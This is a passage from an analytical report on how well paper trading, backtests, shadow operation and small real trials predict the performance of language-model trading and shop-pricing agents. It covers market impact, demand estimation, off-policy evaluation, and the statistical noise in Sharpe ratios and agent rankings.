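*R_p* is the portfolio's return, *R_f* is the riskless return and *R_m* is the market's return, for which the team used Bitcoin's. Beta, *β*, measures how strongly the portfolio tends to move with Bitcoin. Bitcoin gained 11.63% in these four weeks, so a method with substantial exposure to it needed a large gain to reach an alpha of zero. None of the four methods reached that level with real money, and none beat Bitcoin's return.

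Alpha in the backtest differed from alpha in real trading by an average of 58.85 points, compared with 28.51 for paper trading. For the Sharpe ratio, the gap fell from 1.91 to 0.94, but for return it fell by only about 9%, from 3.18 to 2.90 points. Yu, Zhou and colleagues conclude that paper trading matches real results more closely than backtesting does, but not exactly.

The alpha figures must be annualised, because a method that lost 14.74% can't have fallen 284 points short of anything in four weeks. The average gaps over the four weeks are closer to 4.5 and 2.2 points.

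The Sharpe ratios are harder to accept. With real money, LSTM lost 0.33% in four weeks, or roughly 4% a year, so its Sharpe ratio of −4.88 would require annual volatility of only about 1%. Yet its maximum drawdown over the period was 7.66%, far too large for a portfolio with such low volatility. The team may have calculated the two figures from different series of returns. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the halving of the Sharpe gap is weak evidence.

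### Four methods, one language model

TRA alone accounts for 62% of the average improvement in alpha across the four methods. For all three machine-learning methods, the paper-trading results were closer to the real ones on return, alpha and Sharpe ratio. Their average gap in return fell from 3.42 points to 1.73.

For Qwen, however, the backtest was closer to the real results than paper trading was. Its backtest return was 2.46 points from its real return, while its paper return was 6.38 points away. Its paper alpha and Sharpe ratio were also further from the real figures than the backtest ones were. Qwen was the only method whose alpha changed sign, from positive on paper to negative with real money, so an owner who relied on the paper result would have thought Qwen was adding value.

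Paper trading predicted real-money results better than a backtest did for the three conventional programs, but worse for the only language model. Four methods are too few to be confident in either finding. Three of the four earned less with real money than on paper, but at least three would do so about 31% of the time if each method had an even chance of earning less.

Qwen may also have made different trades in its paper and real accounts. The machine-learning methods ran with a fixed random seed, so they should repeat a decision given the same data, but a language model can give a different answer to the same prompt. Qwen's prompt also listed its positions and up to five recent decisions, so one different answer would have changed the prompts that followed. In the replay test by Barton and colleagues, two newer Qwen models usually changed their choice when they faced the same situation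 again. Those models had to trade in that test, so they may have been less consistent than Qwen was here. Even so, Qwen's two accounts could easily have diverged for reasons unrelated to execution.

Averaging may also make the backtest look closer to real trading than the paper run does, even if the backtest's fills were worse. Yu, Zhou and colleagues ran each historical backtest of a language model three times and averaged the results, but they don't describe doing this for paper or real trading. If they also averaged the backtest for these four weeks, it would have been less affected by chance than a single paper run.

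The longer comparison also suggests that fills weren't the main cause. From June to September, Qwen gained 11.4% in the backtest and 37.8% on paper, the largest gap of any of the 14 methods, even though it had the smallest difference between its intended and actual trade prices. Across all 14, the size of the gap had almost no correlation with delay (0.05) or price difference (−0.15). With so few methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be statistically significant, so these results can't rule out a moderate effect.

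The paper's text and tables appear to use different units for the price differences in real trading. According to the text, the average difference for the four methods rose from 0.31% in paper trading to 1.86% with real money. The table for real trading lists the same figures as per thousand, which would make them 0.031% and 0.186%. If the table is correct, the real-money difference on a $10,000 order would be about $19, not $186.

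Per thousand is probably the right unit. The text also gives differences in order size as percentages, although both tables label them as per thousand. The three machine-learning methods took less than 15 seconds on average to trade, so a typical difference of nearly 2% would be surprising in large cryptocurrencies. In either unit, the difference was six times as large with real money. But the paper-trading figures seem to cover the whole period from June, so part of the increase may reflect different market conditions.

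The units also affect how much of Qwen's 6.38-point gap could come from execution prices. Its price difference was 0.95 larger with real money than on paper. If that means 0.95 per thousand, which is more plausible, Qwen would have had to trade about 67 times the account's value in four weeks, with every difference going against it, to lose 6.38% of the account this way. If it means 0.95%, less than seven times the account's value would have been enough. On the per-thousand reading, execution prices explain only a small part of the gap unless Qwen traded extremely often.

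A better test would have Qwen decide once and send the same order to the paper and real accounts. Any difference in the results would then come from what happened to the order. The tester could also run several paper copies alongside the real account to measure how much Qwen's results vary by chance.

### A paper engine without slippage or funding

OKX's practice environment at least imitates an exchange. The software behind DXAP, the successor to DX Terminal Pro, is much simpler. DXAP's agents trade perpetual futures at live prices from Hyperliquid, mostly with fictional money. The software fills orders at the exchange's current reference price with no slippage, and it neither charges nor pays funding. Some agents still recorded funding income they had invented.

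The software also uses a maintenance margin of 0.4% for every position. Barton and colleagues estimate that it liquidates positions about twice as late as Hyperliquid would. This greatly affects the results, because liquidations made up only 3.2% of the 6,400 closed positions they analysed but 74% of the gross losses. Real accounts would have had more liquidations, including some of positions that later recovered in the simulation.

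The agents lost money even with these advantages. From 8 June to 26 July 2026, they lost $217,000 after fees of 5.5 basis points on each purchase or sale, and would have lost $148,000 without fees. The $69,000 difference suggests that each basis point of slippage would have cost them about another $12,500, assuming they had traded in the same way.

Barton and colleagues compared the agents with ordinary traders on Hyperliquid whose accounts held between $1,000 and $100,000. In the four days to 15 August, the agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades and the human traders on 50%, although both typically held positions for about two hours. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the human traders made money overall.

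The human traders had to deal with real fills and most of the agents didn't, so adding slippage would probably widen the gap. The effect of funding is less certain, but about 78% of the agents' new positions were bets on a rise, compared with about 60% of the human traders', so the agents would have paid more whenever funding was payable on such bets. Late liquidation could have helped or hurt the agents, since it lets some positions recover and others lose more.

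The comparison has problems that better fills wouldn't fix. Barton and colleagues took the human traders from a leaderboard, which may overrepresent people who trade well. The agents' 353 trades also weren't independent, because trades on the same day depend on the same market moves. Ordinary statistics would put a margin of error of about five percentage points on the agents' 41% success rate, but Barton and colleagues warn that such margins are about 2.5 times too narrow in their data. Correcting for this widens the margin to about 13 points, enough to cover the whole gap. The weekly gap of 38 points is harder to attribute to chance, but the agents preferred to bet on rises, which could have made that week unusually bad for them.

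Perfect fills also affect the study's advice to users. Barton and colleagues calculate that closing each position automatically after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 39 basis points. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding liquidations. In a fast-moving market, a real order to sell at a 2% loss may fill at 3%, so part of that benefit could disappear. But earlier liquidations on a real exchange could make the rule more valuable, so the estimate could be too high or too low.

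DXAP also had a small group of real accounts, with 5,035 fills and positions ranging from $14 to $2,000. Comparing these fills with those of the paper accounts could have helped show how closely the two match. But Barton and colleagues analysed the fleet as a single population, so their results don't show whether the real accounts got worse fills.

### Records that mix simulated and real orders

Hygentra, a company that develops trading agents, has also published results that mix simulated and real trades. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,627 positions that the company's four agents closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026. Of these, 2,144 were simulated at live prices and 483, or 18%, were real orders on Hyperliquid.

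The average position earned 0.050% after assumed fees of 0.09% for buying and selling together, but before funding. Another 0.05% in slippage or funding on each position would have wiped out the profit. The real orders all came after 20 July, so comparing them with the earlier simulated ones would mix the effects of real execution and a different market.

The weeks with real orders also included a failure that most fill rules would miss. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration change prevented Hygentra's software from closing positions at their loss limits or profit targets, and the market rose sharply during that time. Other processes eventually closed 30 positions. These positions accounted for one agent's apparent profit over the full six months, as its returns added up to 9.9 percentage points with them and −4.7 points without them.

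## How markets and customers would have responded

A live feed records what happened without the agent, even if the fill rule includes a realistic spread, fee and delay. A real order might have moved the price, caused other traders to react, and changed the next day's data. Such responses hardly matter for a small order in a large market, but they can determine whether an agent that changes a shop's prices makes a profit.

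### The same order in a large market and a small one

LiveTradeBench assumes that its agents' trades would not have moved prices. Traders and researchers commonly estimate such movements with the square-root rule for market impact:

$$I \approx c\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{Q}{V}}$$

Here *I* is the average price movement, *σ* is the asset's daily volatility, *Q* is the size of the order, *V* is the day's trading volume and *c* is a constant, usually close to 1. Under this rule, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

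The evidence for the rule in stock markets is strong. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024) uses almost eight years of Tokyo Stock Exchange records that track individual traders. It estimates the exponent separately for 2,299 sets of stock data. The exponent averaged 0.489, or 0.500 after correction for a small bias, and *c* averaged 0.842. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimates a *c* of 0.69 for Apple, one of the stocks in LiveTradeBench. The public data don't show which trades belong to the same trader, so Vasaikar had to guess how to group them. This probably inflates the estimate, and Vasaikar also gives a corrected value of 0.34.

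Suppose that $10 billion of Apple shares change hands in a day and that daily volatility is 1.5%. An agent's $10,000 order is then a millionth of the day's volume:

$$0.69 \times 1.5\% \times \sqrt{0.000001} \approx 0.001\%$$

On a $250 share, that is about a quarter of a cent. This estimate applies the rule to a smaller order than any in Vasaikar's sample, where the smallest were a ten-thousandth of daily volume, or $1 million here. In *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025), which covers European stock-index futures, the relationship becomes noisy below about five millionths of daily volume, and impact there may be proportional to order size. That would make the effect of a $10,000 order even smaller. LiveTradeBench's assumption is safe for large stocks.

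Now suppose the agent spends $10,000 on a prediction contract that costs 20 cents, trades $40,000 a day and has a daily volatility of 5 cents. The order is a quarter of the day's volume:

$$0.69 \times 5\text{¢} \times \sqrt{0.25} \approx 1.7\text{¢}$$

This is almost 9% of the contract's price. The calculation is only illustrative, since it uses Apple's constant for a very different market. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) explains that the rule also holds only for orders that are a small share of volume and that traders carry out neither very quickly nor very slowly. An order for a quarter of the day's volume is too large to meet the first condition.

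Actual Polymarket trades suggest a similar order of magnitude. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, used 173.7 million trades to estimate how much net buying (purchases minus sales) accompanies a price rise of 5 cents (five percentage points). The median was $21,773, ranging from $5,171 in the least prominent fifth of contracts to $56,927 in the most prominent fifth. They assume that each extra dollar has the same effect, so $10,000 of net buying would accompany a rise of 9.7 cents in the least prominent fifth and 0.9 cents in the most prominent.

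These figures cover only the 43% of the contracts' outcome tokens that showed a detectable effect. Good news can also raise the price while prompting people to buy, so buying may not have caused all of the price movement.

LiveTradeBench's Polymarket accounts started with $500 each, too little to move the price of a popular contract much. The bid-ask spread would have mattered more, and the rule for filling simulated orders could have included it. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, studied 600 Polymarket contracts and found a median spread of 4% of the price for those near 50 cents and 18% for those below 10 cents. Popular contracts probably have narrower spreads. But an owner who gave the same agent $10,000 would pay the spread and also get worse prices, because the agent's larger orders would move the market.

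### After the order

A fill rule can charge the agent an extra 1.7 cents for its purchase, but the next price in the feed still comes from a market that never received the order.

Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how real markets respond after a bet moves the price. In each of 817 markets on Manifold, a prediction site, they randomly chose to place a bet that raised the price by five points, place one that lowered it by five points, or do nothing. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly within the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. It faded more in markets with many traders and in those where another site gave odds on the same question.

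Manifold's users played mainly for reputation and donations to charity, but a follow-up with a currency exchangeable for dollars gave broadly similar results. In an older racetrack experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi discuss, the effect of random bets disappeared within about 20 minutes. A tester therefore can't apply one standard correction for how quickly prices recover.

The ledger could overstate or understate the value of a real account. If the agent's purchase raises the price and the price stays up, a real account gains value that the ledger doesn't record. When the agent sells, it pushes the price down again and may lose that gain.

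Real orders could also change an agent's later decisions, because they would alter the price history it reads. On 17 October 2025, most LiveTradeBench agents added to their bets on a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine, citing "a significant price jump to 0.18" as confirmation. If they had been placing large real orders, their own buying could have caused some of that jump.

### Many agents at once

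Four days earlier, most of the 21 agents had switched from No to Yes on the same contract after two seemingly hopeful news stories. The price barely moved and they made nothing. Yu and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to news, which is fair, but real orders might themselves have raised the price. If each of the 21 agents had $10,000 and put a tenth of it into Yes, they would have spent $21,000 in total. By Ibrahim and Zaki's estimate for the most prominent contracts, that much buying is associated with a rise of about 1.8 cents, roughly a tenth of the price. The first agents to buy would have made a paper gain at the expense of the last.

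In DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the memecoin FEET within one hour, and agents made 441 purchases in the busiest minute. The agents couldn't talk to one another, but they all saw the same market data, and each purchase raised the trading volume and momentum that later agents saw.

The agents also sold in crowds. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 episodes in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. In the largest rush, agents sold a token called POOPCOIN 438 times, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between sellers. Over the three weeks, the average overlap between two accounts' portfolios rose from 0.304 to 0.473, on a scale where 0 means no tokens in common and 1 means identical sets.

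Barton and colleagues don't attribute the herding to a single cause. The agents shared a model and a prompt template as well as market data, and human traders also chase whatever is attracting attention. The agents also didn't all trade in the same direction. Users' settings and existing holdings differed, and 92.9% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it.

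In a test with fictional money, 1,544 simulated purchases would not have raised the token's trading volume or price. Every agent could have bought at about the same price, so the test would have understated how much the rush to buy cost them. The rush might not even have happened in the test, because later agents would have seen a quiet market and had less reason to join in.

A tester can reveal this behaviour without real money, as long as the market responds to the agents' orders. In Barton and colleagues' earlier simulation, agents traded a worthless currency in a market of their own, and similar rushes occurred.

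The agents in DXAP, whose orders were mostly simulated, also tended to choose the same assets. Each agent saw a list of nine contracts: the three biggest gainers, the three biggest losers and the three most heavily traded. The agents opened 46.5% of their new positions in these contracts, compared with 8.9% if they had picked at random. The third-biggest gainer, which was on the list, attracted about 1.75 times as many new positions as the fourth, which wasn't. Real orders from enough agents could keep a thinly traded contract on the list and attract still more buyers, but simulated orders have no such effect.

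A crowd of agents would move prices much less in a large market. If 1,544 agents each bought $10,000 of Apple shares, their purchases would total $15.4 million. Under the earlier assumptions, a single order of that size would raise the price by about 0.04%.

### What a shop's sales figures leave out

Shopkeepers change prices on purpose, so a test can't assume that the agent has no effect. Suppose a shop sells 100 units a day at $2.00 each and pays $1.00 for them, for a profit of $100. The agent would charge $2.50. Its profit depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. With a constant elasticity *ε*, the shop sells

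$$q = 100 \times \left(\frac{2.50}{2.00}\right)^{\varepsilon}$$

units, and earns $1.50 on each.

| Elasticity | Units sold at $2.50 | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (nobody reacts) | 100 | $150 |
| −1 | 80 | $120 |
| −1.8 | 67 | $100 |
| −2.5 | 57 | $86 |

A ledger that credits the agent with the real shop's 100 sales uses the first row, which is almost certainly too generous. The agent's decision is good if the elasticity is −1 and bad if it is −2.5, but a feed from a shop that always charges $2.00 can't be used to tell which is right.

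Negotiations are harder to simulate than stock trades. If the agent had offered a supplier $0.90 instead of $1.00, the supplier might have accepted, refused or suggested $0.95, but the records contain only the supplier's replies to the human manager. An agent's order in a stock market can be a millionth of the day's trading, but in a negotiation the agent is one of two parties, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how the other responds.

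Refunds raise the same problem over a longer period. Suppose a customer who comes back will bring in $20 of profit. A $2 refund then pays for itself if it raises the chance that the customer comes back by more than ten percentage points. If the manager refused the refund, the shop's records show whether the customer came back, but not whether they would have come back after a refund.

A complaint can take several messages to resolve. If the agent's first reply differs from the manager's, the customer's next recorded message doesn't answer what the agent wrote. The tester can grade the first reply, but can't use the rest of the recorded conversation as if the agent had taken part in it.

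### Estimating the response from past data

One remedy is to fit a demand model, which predicts sales from information such as price, weather and day of the week. The ledger uses the predicted sales in place of the recorded ones. *Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit* (2022) describes a test of this kind for car loans. The researchers couldn't try their pricing method on live customers, so they used a logistic regression to predict whether each customer would accept a new price. They caution that the choice of model and input data affects the estimated performance.

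A demand model also assumes that the shop's past prices reveal the effect of price on sales. If the manager charged more for cold drinks on hot days, sales and prices would have risen together, and a model that ignored the weather could wrongly suggest that higher prices don't deter customers. Even a reasonable estimate may be too imprecise to show whether a price change would raise profit. If the shop's elasticity is −1.8, give or take 0.5, the agent's profit at $2.50 could be from about $90 to $112, compared with $100 at the current price.

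The second remedy is off-policy evaluation, which estimates how an untried policy would perform from logged decisions made under a different one. A policy here is any rule for choosing an action, such as a price. The simplest version reweights past results:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

In logged situation *xᵢ*, the shop took action *aᵢ* and earned *rᵢ*. The shop had probability *μ* of taking that action, and the agent would have had probability *π*. Suppose the shop chose its price at random each day for 100 days, with a one-in-five chance of charging $2.50. To evaluate an agent that always charges $2.50, the formula gives the days when the shop charged that price a weight of five and all other days a weight of zero. The estimate uses only about 20 days of data, but it doesn't depend on any assumption about the shape of the demand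 curve.

If the shop never charged $2.50, the method has no data at that price to reweight. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022), which applies off-policy evaluation to coupons, notes more generally that logs contain no information about the reward from actions nobody took. Elmachtoub, Gupta and Zhao (2023), in *Balanced Off-Policy Evaluation for Personalized Pricing*, warn that such gaps are common in pricing, where past prices often varied little or followed a fixed rule. Their alternative chooses weights that minimise the worst-case error across a range of plausible revenue functions, and it did well on a real pricing dataset. But the tester must decide which revenue functions are plausible, which brings back some of the assumptions of a demand model.

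A shop's past prices also shape its customers' expectations. People who are used to a 20% discount may see 10% as a price rise. A simulated experiment in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) allows for this by including a log from seven successive pricing policies, each of which got customers used to a different discount. A real shop that has always offered the same discount has no such data, even if it has years of sales records.

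*Dynamic Pricing on E-commerce Platform with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a simpler check that an e-commerce platform used before letting an algorithm set real prices. The check averaged the rewards from only those past occasions when the logged price was close to the one the algorithm would have chosen. But those occasions may have been unusual. If managers charged high prices mainly when demand was strong, an algorithm that always charges high prices will look better than it is.

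None of these pricing studies tests a language-model agent. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does test seven language models as supermarket managers who control prices, suppliers and stock, but it uses a simulation that draws on real data. Only a few of the models kept the supermarket running for the full 180 days, and even the best did much worse than a reference policy with privileged information.

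Off-policy evaluation would be difficult to apply to such an agent. Because the model's answers vary, the tester would have to run it many times on each logged situation to estimate the probability of each action. The agent's actions also affect later situations, so the tester would have to compare whole sequences of decisions. If the agent has a 50% chance of matching the manager's decision each day, its chance of matching 30 in a row is about one in a billion, so almost no logged month would resemble the agent's. Treating each day separately avoids this problem but assumes that today's prices and orders don't affect tomorrow's customers or stock.

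### Shadow operation and a small real trial

In shadow operation, the agent receives the same information as a human manager and records what it would do, but only the manager's decisions take effect. The real outcome applies to both when they agree, but when they disagree, the feed shows only how the manager's choice turned out. The main benefit is a list of disagreements, some of which the owner can judge without further data, such as when the agent fails to reorder a product or tries to buy from a supplier that doesn't exist.

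The tester has to choose whether the effects of the agent's decisions carry over from one day to the next. Resetting the ledger to the real shop's stock and cash every morning keeps the agent's situation realistic, but an agent that forgets to order drinks on Monday will still have them in stock on Tuesday. If the ledger runs on instead, mistakes accumulate, but the agent's shop gradually becomes different from the one whose customers appear in the feed.

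With either option, the tester can ask the agent to predict the next day's sales at the manager's price and compare the prediction with actual sales. This doesn't require knowing what would have happened at another price. An agent that predicts badly probably shouldn't be setting prices, but one that predicts sales well at $2.00 may still be wrong about sales at $2.50.

The owner can find out how customers respond to a price of $2.50 by charging it on randomly chosen days. Choosing the days at random stops hot weather or holidays from systematically distorting the comparison. If the elasticity is −2.5, ten days at the higher price would cost about $141 in lost profit, which may be less than the cost of building a good demand model. But regular customers might wait for a cheaper day, which would make them look more sensitive to price than they are. Others might accept the higher price for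 ten days but switch to another shop after a month.

The trial also gives the shop the price variation it needs to evaluate other agents later. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) explains that trying mostly the actions that seem profitable gives more precise estimates for them, but may leave no data on an action that a future agent would take. An owner who expects to test several agents might therefore try $1.80 and $2.20 as well.

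A trial can cover complaints too, for example by giving the agent a random tenth of them and limiting each refund to $10. Suppliers are harder to randomise because a small shop may have only one for a product, and a supplier who has agreed to $0.90 will probably remember that price when the manager returns.

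## What a few weeks of live testing can show, and what it costs

A shopkeeper can learn something from ten days at a higher price because daily sales are fairly steady, but trading returns vary much more. GPT-4.1, the best stock trader in LiveTradeBench, earned about 0.12% a day on average, while the standard deviation of its daily returns was about 0.66%, more than five times as large. A few lucky or unlucky days could therefore have changed its place in the ranking.

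In a closed simulation, a tester can generate as many price histories as the budget allows, but a live test in the autumn of 2025 has only one. Xu and colleagues point out that rerunning an agent on the same days measures the randomness in its answers and doesn't create an independent market history.

### How long a record has to be

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its error due to chance. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, derived it for the Sharpe ratio. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, uses a version for daily returns, which becomes the following when annualised:

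$$SE \approx \sqrt{252}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac{1}{2}SR_d^2}{T-1}}$$

*SR_d* is the daily Sharpe ratio and *T* is the number of days. The formula assumes that returns follow a bell curve and that one day's return doesn't help predict the next. Yu and colleagues report an annualised Sharpe ratio of 2.64 for GPT-4.1 on stocks, which is 0.166 per day. With 50 trading days, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{252}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+0.0138}{49}} \approx 2.3$$

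Two standard errors either side of 2.64 is a range of about −1.9 to 7.2, so the result is compatible both with an extraordinary trader and with one that would lose money in the long run.

For realistic Sharpe ratios, the *SR_d* term hardly matters, and the standard error is about one divided by the square root of the number of years. After four years it is about 0.5, so a Sharpe ratio of 1, which most investors would be happy with, is two standard errors above zero. An agent whose true ratio is 1 has only an even chance of measuring at least that high, because the estimate is as likely to fall below 1 as above it. Raising the chance of a result at least two standard errors above zero to 80% takes about eight years.

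| True annual Sharpe ratio | Time until it equals two standard errors | Time for an 80% chance of clearing that bar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 16 years | 32 years |
| 1 | 4 years | 8 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 3 | 5 months | 11 months |

Recording returns every hour wouldn't shorten these times much. It would give a better estimate of volatility, but the average return depends almost entirely on the portfolio's value at the start and the end.

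The formula can also be too optimistic. If good days tend to follow good days, multiplying a daily ratio by the square root of 252 gives the wrong annual figure. Lo found that a similar error with monthly returns can overstate a hedge fund's annual Sharpe ratio by as much as 65%. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) provides a correction for such returns and lists ignoring statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect, among five common mistakes.

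Few published tests are long enough to detect anything but a very high Sharpe ratio. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models. Among the 69 that gave the length of their trading test, the median length was 12 months, and 18 tests lasted six months or less. Only six papers used live or forward tests. The audit covered one curated collection and relied on language models to classify the papers, although a script checked that every supporting quotation was genuine.

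### Picking the best of many

GPT-4.1's score needs another correction because it was the highest of 21. If a tester tries *N* agents without skill, the best of them will still have a good record. With its constants rounded, the approximation that *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* uses for the best agent's average Sharpe ratio is

$$SR_0 \approx SE\,(0.42\,z_1 + 0.58\,z_2)$$

A random draw from a bell curve has a 1 in *N* chance of exceeding the average by more than *z*₁ standard deviations, and a 1 in 2.718*N* chance of exceeding it by more than *z*₂. For 21 agents, *z*₁ is about 1.67 and *z*₂ about 2.11, which makes the bracket 1.92. If the agents' results were independent, the luckiest would, on average, have a Sharpe ratio of about 4.4 over 50 days, well above GPT-4.1's 2.64. The actual threshold is lower because all 21 agents chose from the same 15 stocks, so their results rose and fell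 together.

*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* logged 545 trials before evaluating its planned strategies on 139 days of data. Under the formula, a strategy needed a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and none came near it.

Many researchers don't record how many alternatives they tried. Zhang found 23 papers that reported a number of trials without adjusting their results for it. In 13 of those papers, the number counted repeated runs of a single configuration, which help measure the agent's randomness but don't show how many alternatives the researchers rejected.

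### Comparing agents on the same days

Much of the noise in a return comes from the market, and agents that trade on the same days share it. When share prices dropped on 10 October 2025, all 21 agents in LiveTradeBench lost money. The drop affects every agent's return, but much of it cancels out when a tester subtracts one agent's return from another's. If two agents have the same volatility *σ* and their returns have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation of the difference is

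$$\sigma_d = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

The stock portfolios in LiveTradeBench had an annual volatility of about 10.5%, which is 4.7% over 50 days. If two agents had traded in unrelated periods, the gap between their returns would have a standard error of about 6.6 percentage points. If their returns had a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible for two portfolios of large US stocks, the standard error would fall to 2.1 points.

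GPT-4.1, the best stock trader, beat the worst, a reasoning version of Qwen3, by 4.5 points, slightly more than two of these standard errors. But nobody had picked those two for comparison before the test. Among 21 equally skilled agents whose returns had a correlation of 0.9, the best and worst would differ by about 5.6 points on average, or by 4.0 points if the correlation were 0.95. Luck could therefore account for the whole range of returns on stocks.

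Paired comparison is much more useful to an owner with one question, such as whether a new prompt is better than the old one. Testing both options on the same data can make the estimated difference more precise. When Xue ran a rule-based agent and a buy-and-hold portfolio on the same 30 synthetic price paths, the agent's average return was 13.7 points higher, with a 95% interval of 11.7 to 15.6. The interval would have been about 70% wider if the two had traded on unrelated paths.

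*LiveOption* tests such differences by randomly flipping their signs 50,000 times and counting how often the resulting average is at least as large as the observed one. This works because two equally good models are equally likely to come out ahead in a given market episode. To compare two Sharpe ratios from the same period, Ledoit and Wolf (2008) recommend a time-series bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the record while preserving the dependence between nearby days.

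Even in a paired test, a cautious agent can look less skilled than it is. In LiveTradeBench, Llama 4 Scout kept more than 20% of its portfolio in cash, while GPT-5 usually kept less than 10%. GPT-5's larger stake in stocks gave it an advantage in a rising market that it would probably lose in a falling one.

### How noisy a real fleet is

DX Research Group, the laboratory behind DX Terminal Pro, has published unusually detailed measurements of noise from its later fleet, DXAP. Barton and colleagues found a $3,500 spread between identical templates and now treat any smaller difference between prompts as noise. Other labs could easily run the same check by giving two groups of agents the same prompt.

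The time of day matters too. The team ran identical strategies on schedules that differed by 15 minutes. In one pair, one account lost $88 and the other gained $21. In another, one gained $17 and the other lost $38, and in a third, one gained $9 and the other lost $75. These are small sums for a $10,000 account, but Barton and colleagues say most of the effects researchers compare are even smaller.

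A large number of trades can also make results look more precise than they are. Trades on the same day share the same market moves, so treating DXAP's positions as independent made the intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. Because interval width shrinks with the square root of the number of independent observations, the 6,400 positions provided only as much evidence as about 1,000 independent ones. Barton and colleagues now treat the day as the unit of evidence.

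The team has retracted three findings. One was an apparent advantage in trading a group of synthetic contracts whose prices seemed to lag, but the advantage came from faulty timestamps. The other two each identified a trading style or edition as the only profitable one. A group that happens to trade mostly on good days can look skilful without being so, and when the researchers checked which days each group had traded on, both claims failed within an hour.

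The team withdrew those two claims after a wider check of eight trading styles, six prompt templates and nine cohorts found none with an interval entirely above zero. The closest was a cohort that gained 0.226% per position, with an interval of −0.002% to 0.470%.

Checking the results repeatedly caused another problem. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. As new data arrived, one of the team's p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19, then to 0.0277, so the finding was significant at the usual 5% threshold, then not, then significant again. A tester who can stop whenever the result looks good will report too many false positives, so it's better to fix the end date before the test begins.

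The correlation between the agents' rankings in two successive periods was 0.018, so an agent's rank in the first period was useless for predicting its rank in the second. The agents may have been about equally skilled, or the periods may have been too short to reveal the differences. Either way, an owner choosing between agents would have gained nothing by picking the early leader.

### What shows up sooner than profit

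Agents' decisions can show some things long before their profits do, such as whether they adjust leverage to volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted the fleet's 6,400 positions into six groups by how much the asset's price had fluctuated over the previous 24 hours. Hourly volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the least volatile, but median leverage was exactly five in all six. The correlation between volatility and leverage was −0.001.

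At fivefold leverage, a typical hourly price move meant a gain or loss of about 1.5% of the money put up in the least volatile group and 8.8% in the most volatile. The exchange software liquidated 0.7% of positions in the least volatile group and 4.3% in the most volatile, and the median returns were −0.11% and −0.98%, respectively. An owner could have noticed the constant leverage within days by reading the orders, without waiting for the losses.

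The leverage came largely from the owners' settings. Each step on the five-point risk slider raised it by an average of 0.425, and when owners named a figure in their instructions, the agents mostly followed it. Changing the model might therefore not help. Asking agents to work out how far the price could fall before liquidation did not help either. Agents that stated this distance had 5.8% of their positions liquidated, compared with 1.2% for those that didn't, perhaps because agents mentioned it mainly when they were about to take a large risk. Barton and colleagues suggest that the trading software scale leverage to volatility automatically.

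Testers can also measure rule-following quickly. If an agent breaks no rules in *n* independent decisions, the 95% upper limit on its violation rate is about 3/*n*. An agent that decides every 15 minutes makes 300 decisions in just over three days, so a clean record would put the limit at about 1% if those decisions were independent. In practice the limit would be higher, because decisions on the same day aren't independent. Three calm days also reveal little about what the agent would do in a market crash.

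Some failures are obvious even without statistics, though two profitable weeks could hide them. Within 48 hours, 24 of 35 new DXAP positions lacked the protective orders that should have limited their losses, because the software had hit a quota. One agent opened 31 of its 32 positions under instructions that its owner had deleted, and it was still citing those instructions three weeks later.

Measuring consistency takes a little more work, because the tester has to present the same situation several times, as DX Research Group did when it replayed 416 situations, or run several copies of the agent side by side.

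An agent's response to news is also visible within days. In late August 2025, as large technology shares rose, the average share of cash in LiveTradeBench portfolios fell from 17% to 7.5% within four trading days. Most agents raised their cash share again when prices fell on 10 October. Both changes followed the market, so the agents may have been responding to prices rather than news. A tester could separate the two by giving the news to only half the copies of an agent and comparing the two groups' orders that day.

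Live testing can show what agents do more clearly than whether it makes or loses money. In DXAP, the agents were plainly chasing price moves. In the four hours before they opened a position, the price had moved an average of 1.37% in the direction they were betting on, with an interval of 1.21% to 1.52%. Over the next four hours, it moved an average of 0.07% against them, but the interval ran from 0.16% against to 0.02% in their favour, so the data don't show whether this behaviour lost them money.

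These early measures are better for rejecting an agent than for approving one. An agent that ignores its loss limit isn't ready for real money, however much it has earned in fictional money. But an agent can obey every limit and still lose money steadily. Barton and colleagues tested 16 automatic rules for closing positions, and although 11 clearly improved on the agents' own decisions, none made the fleet profitable.

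### What each test costs

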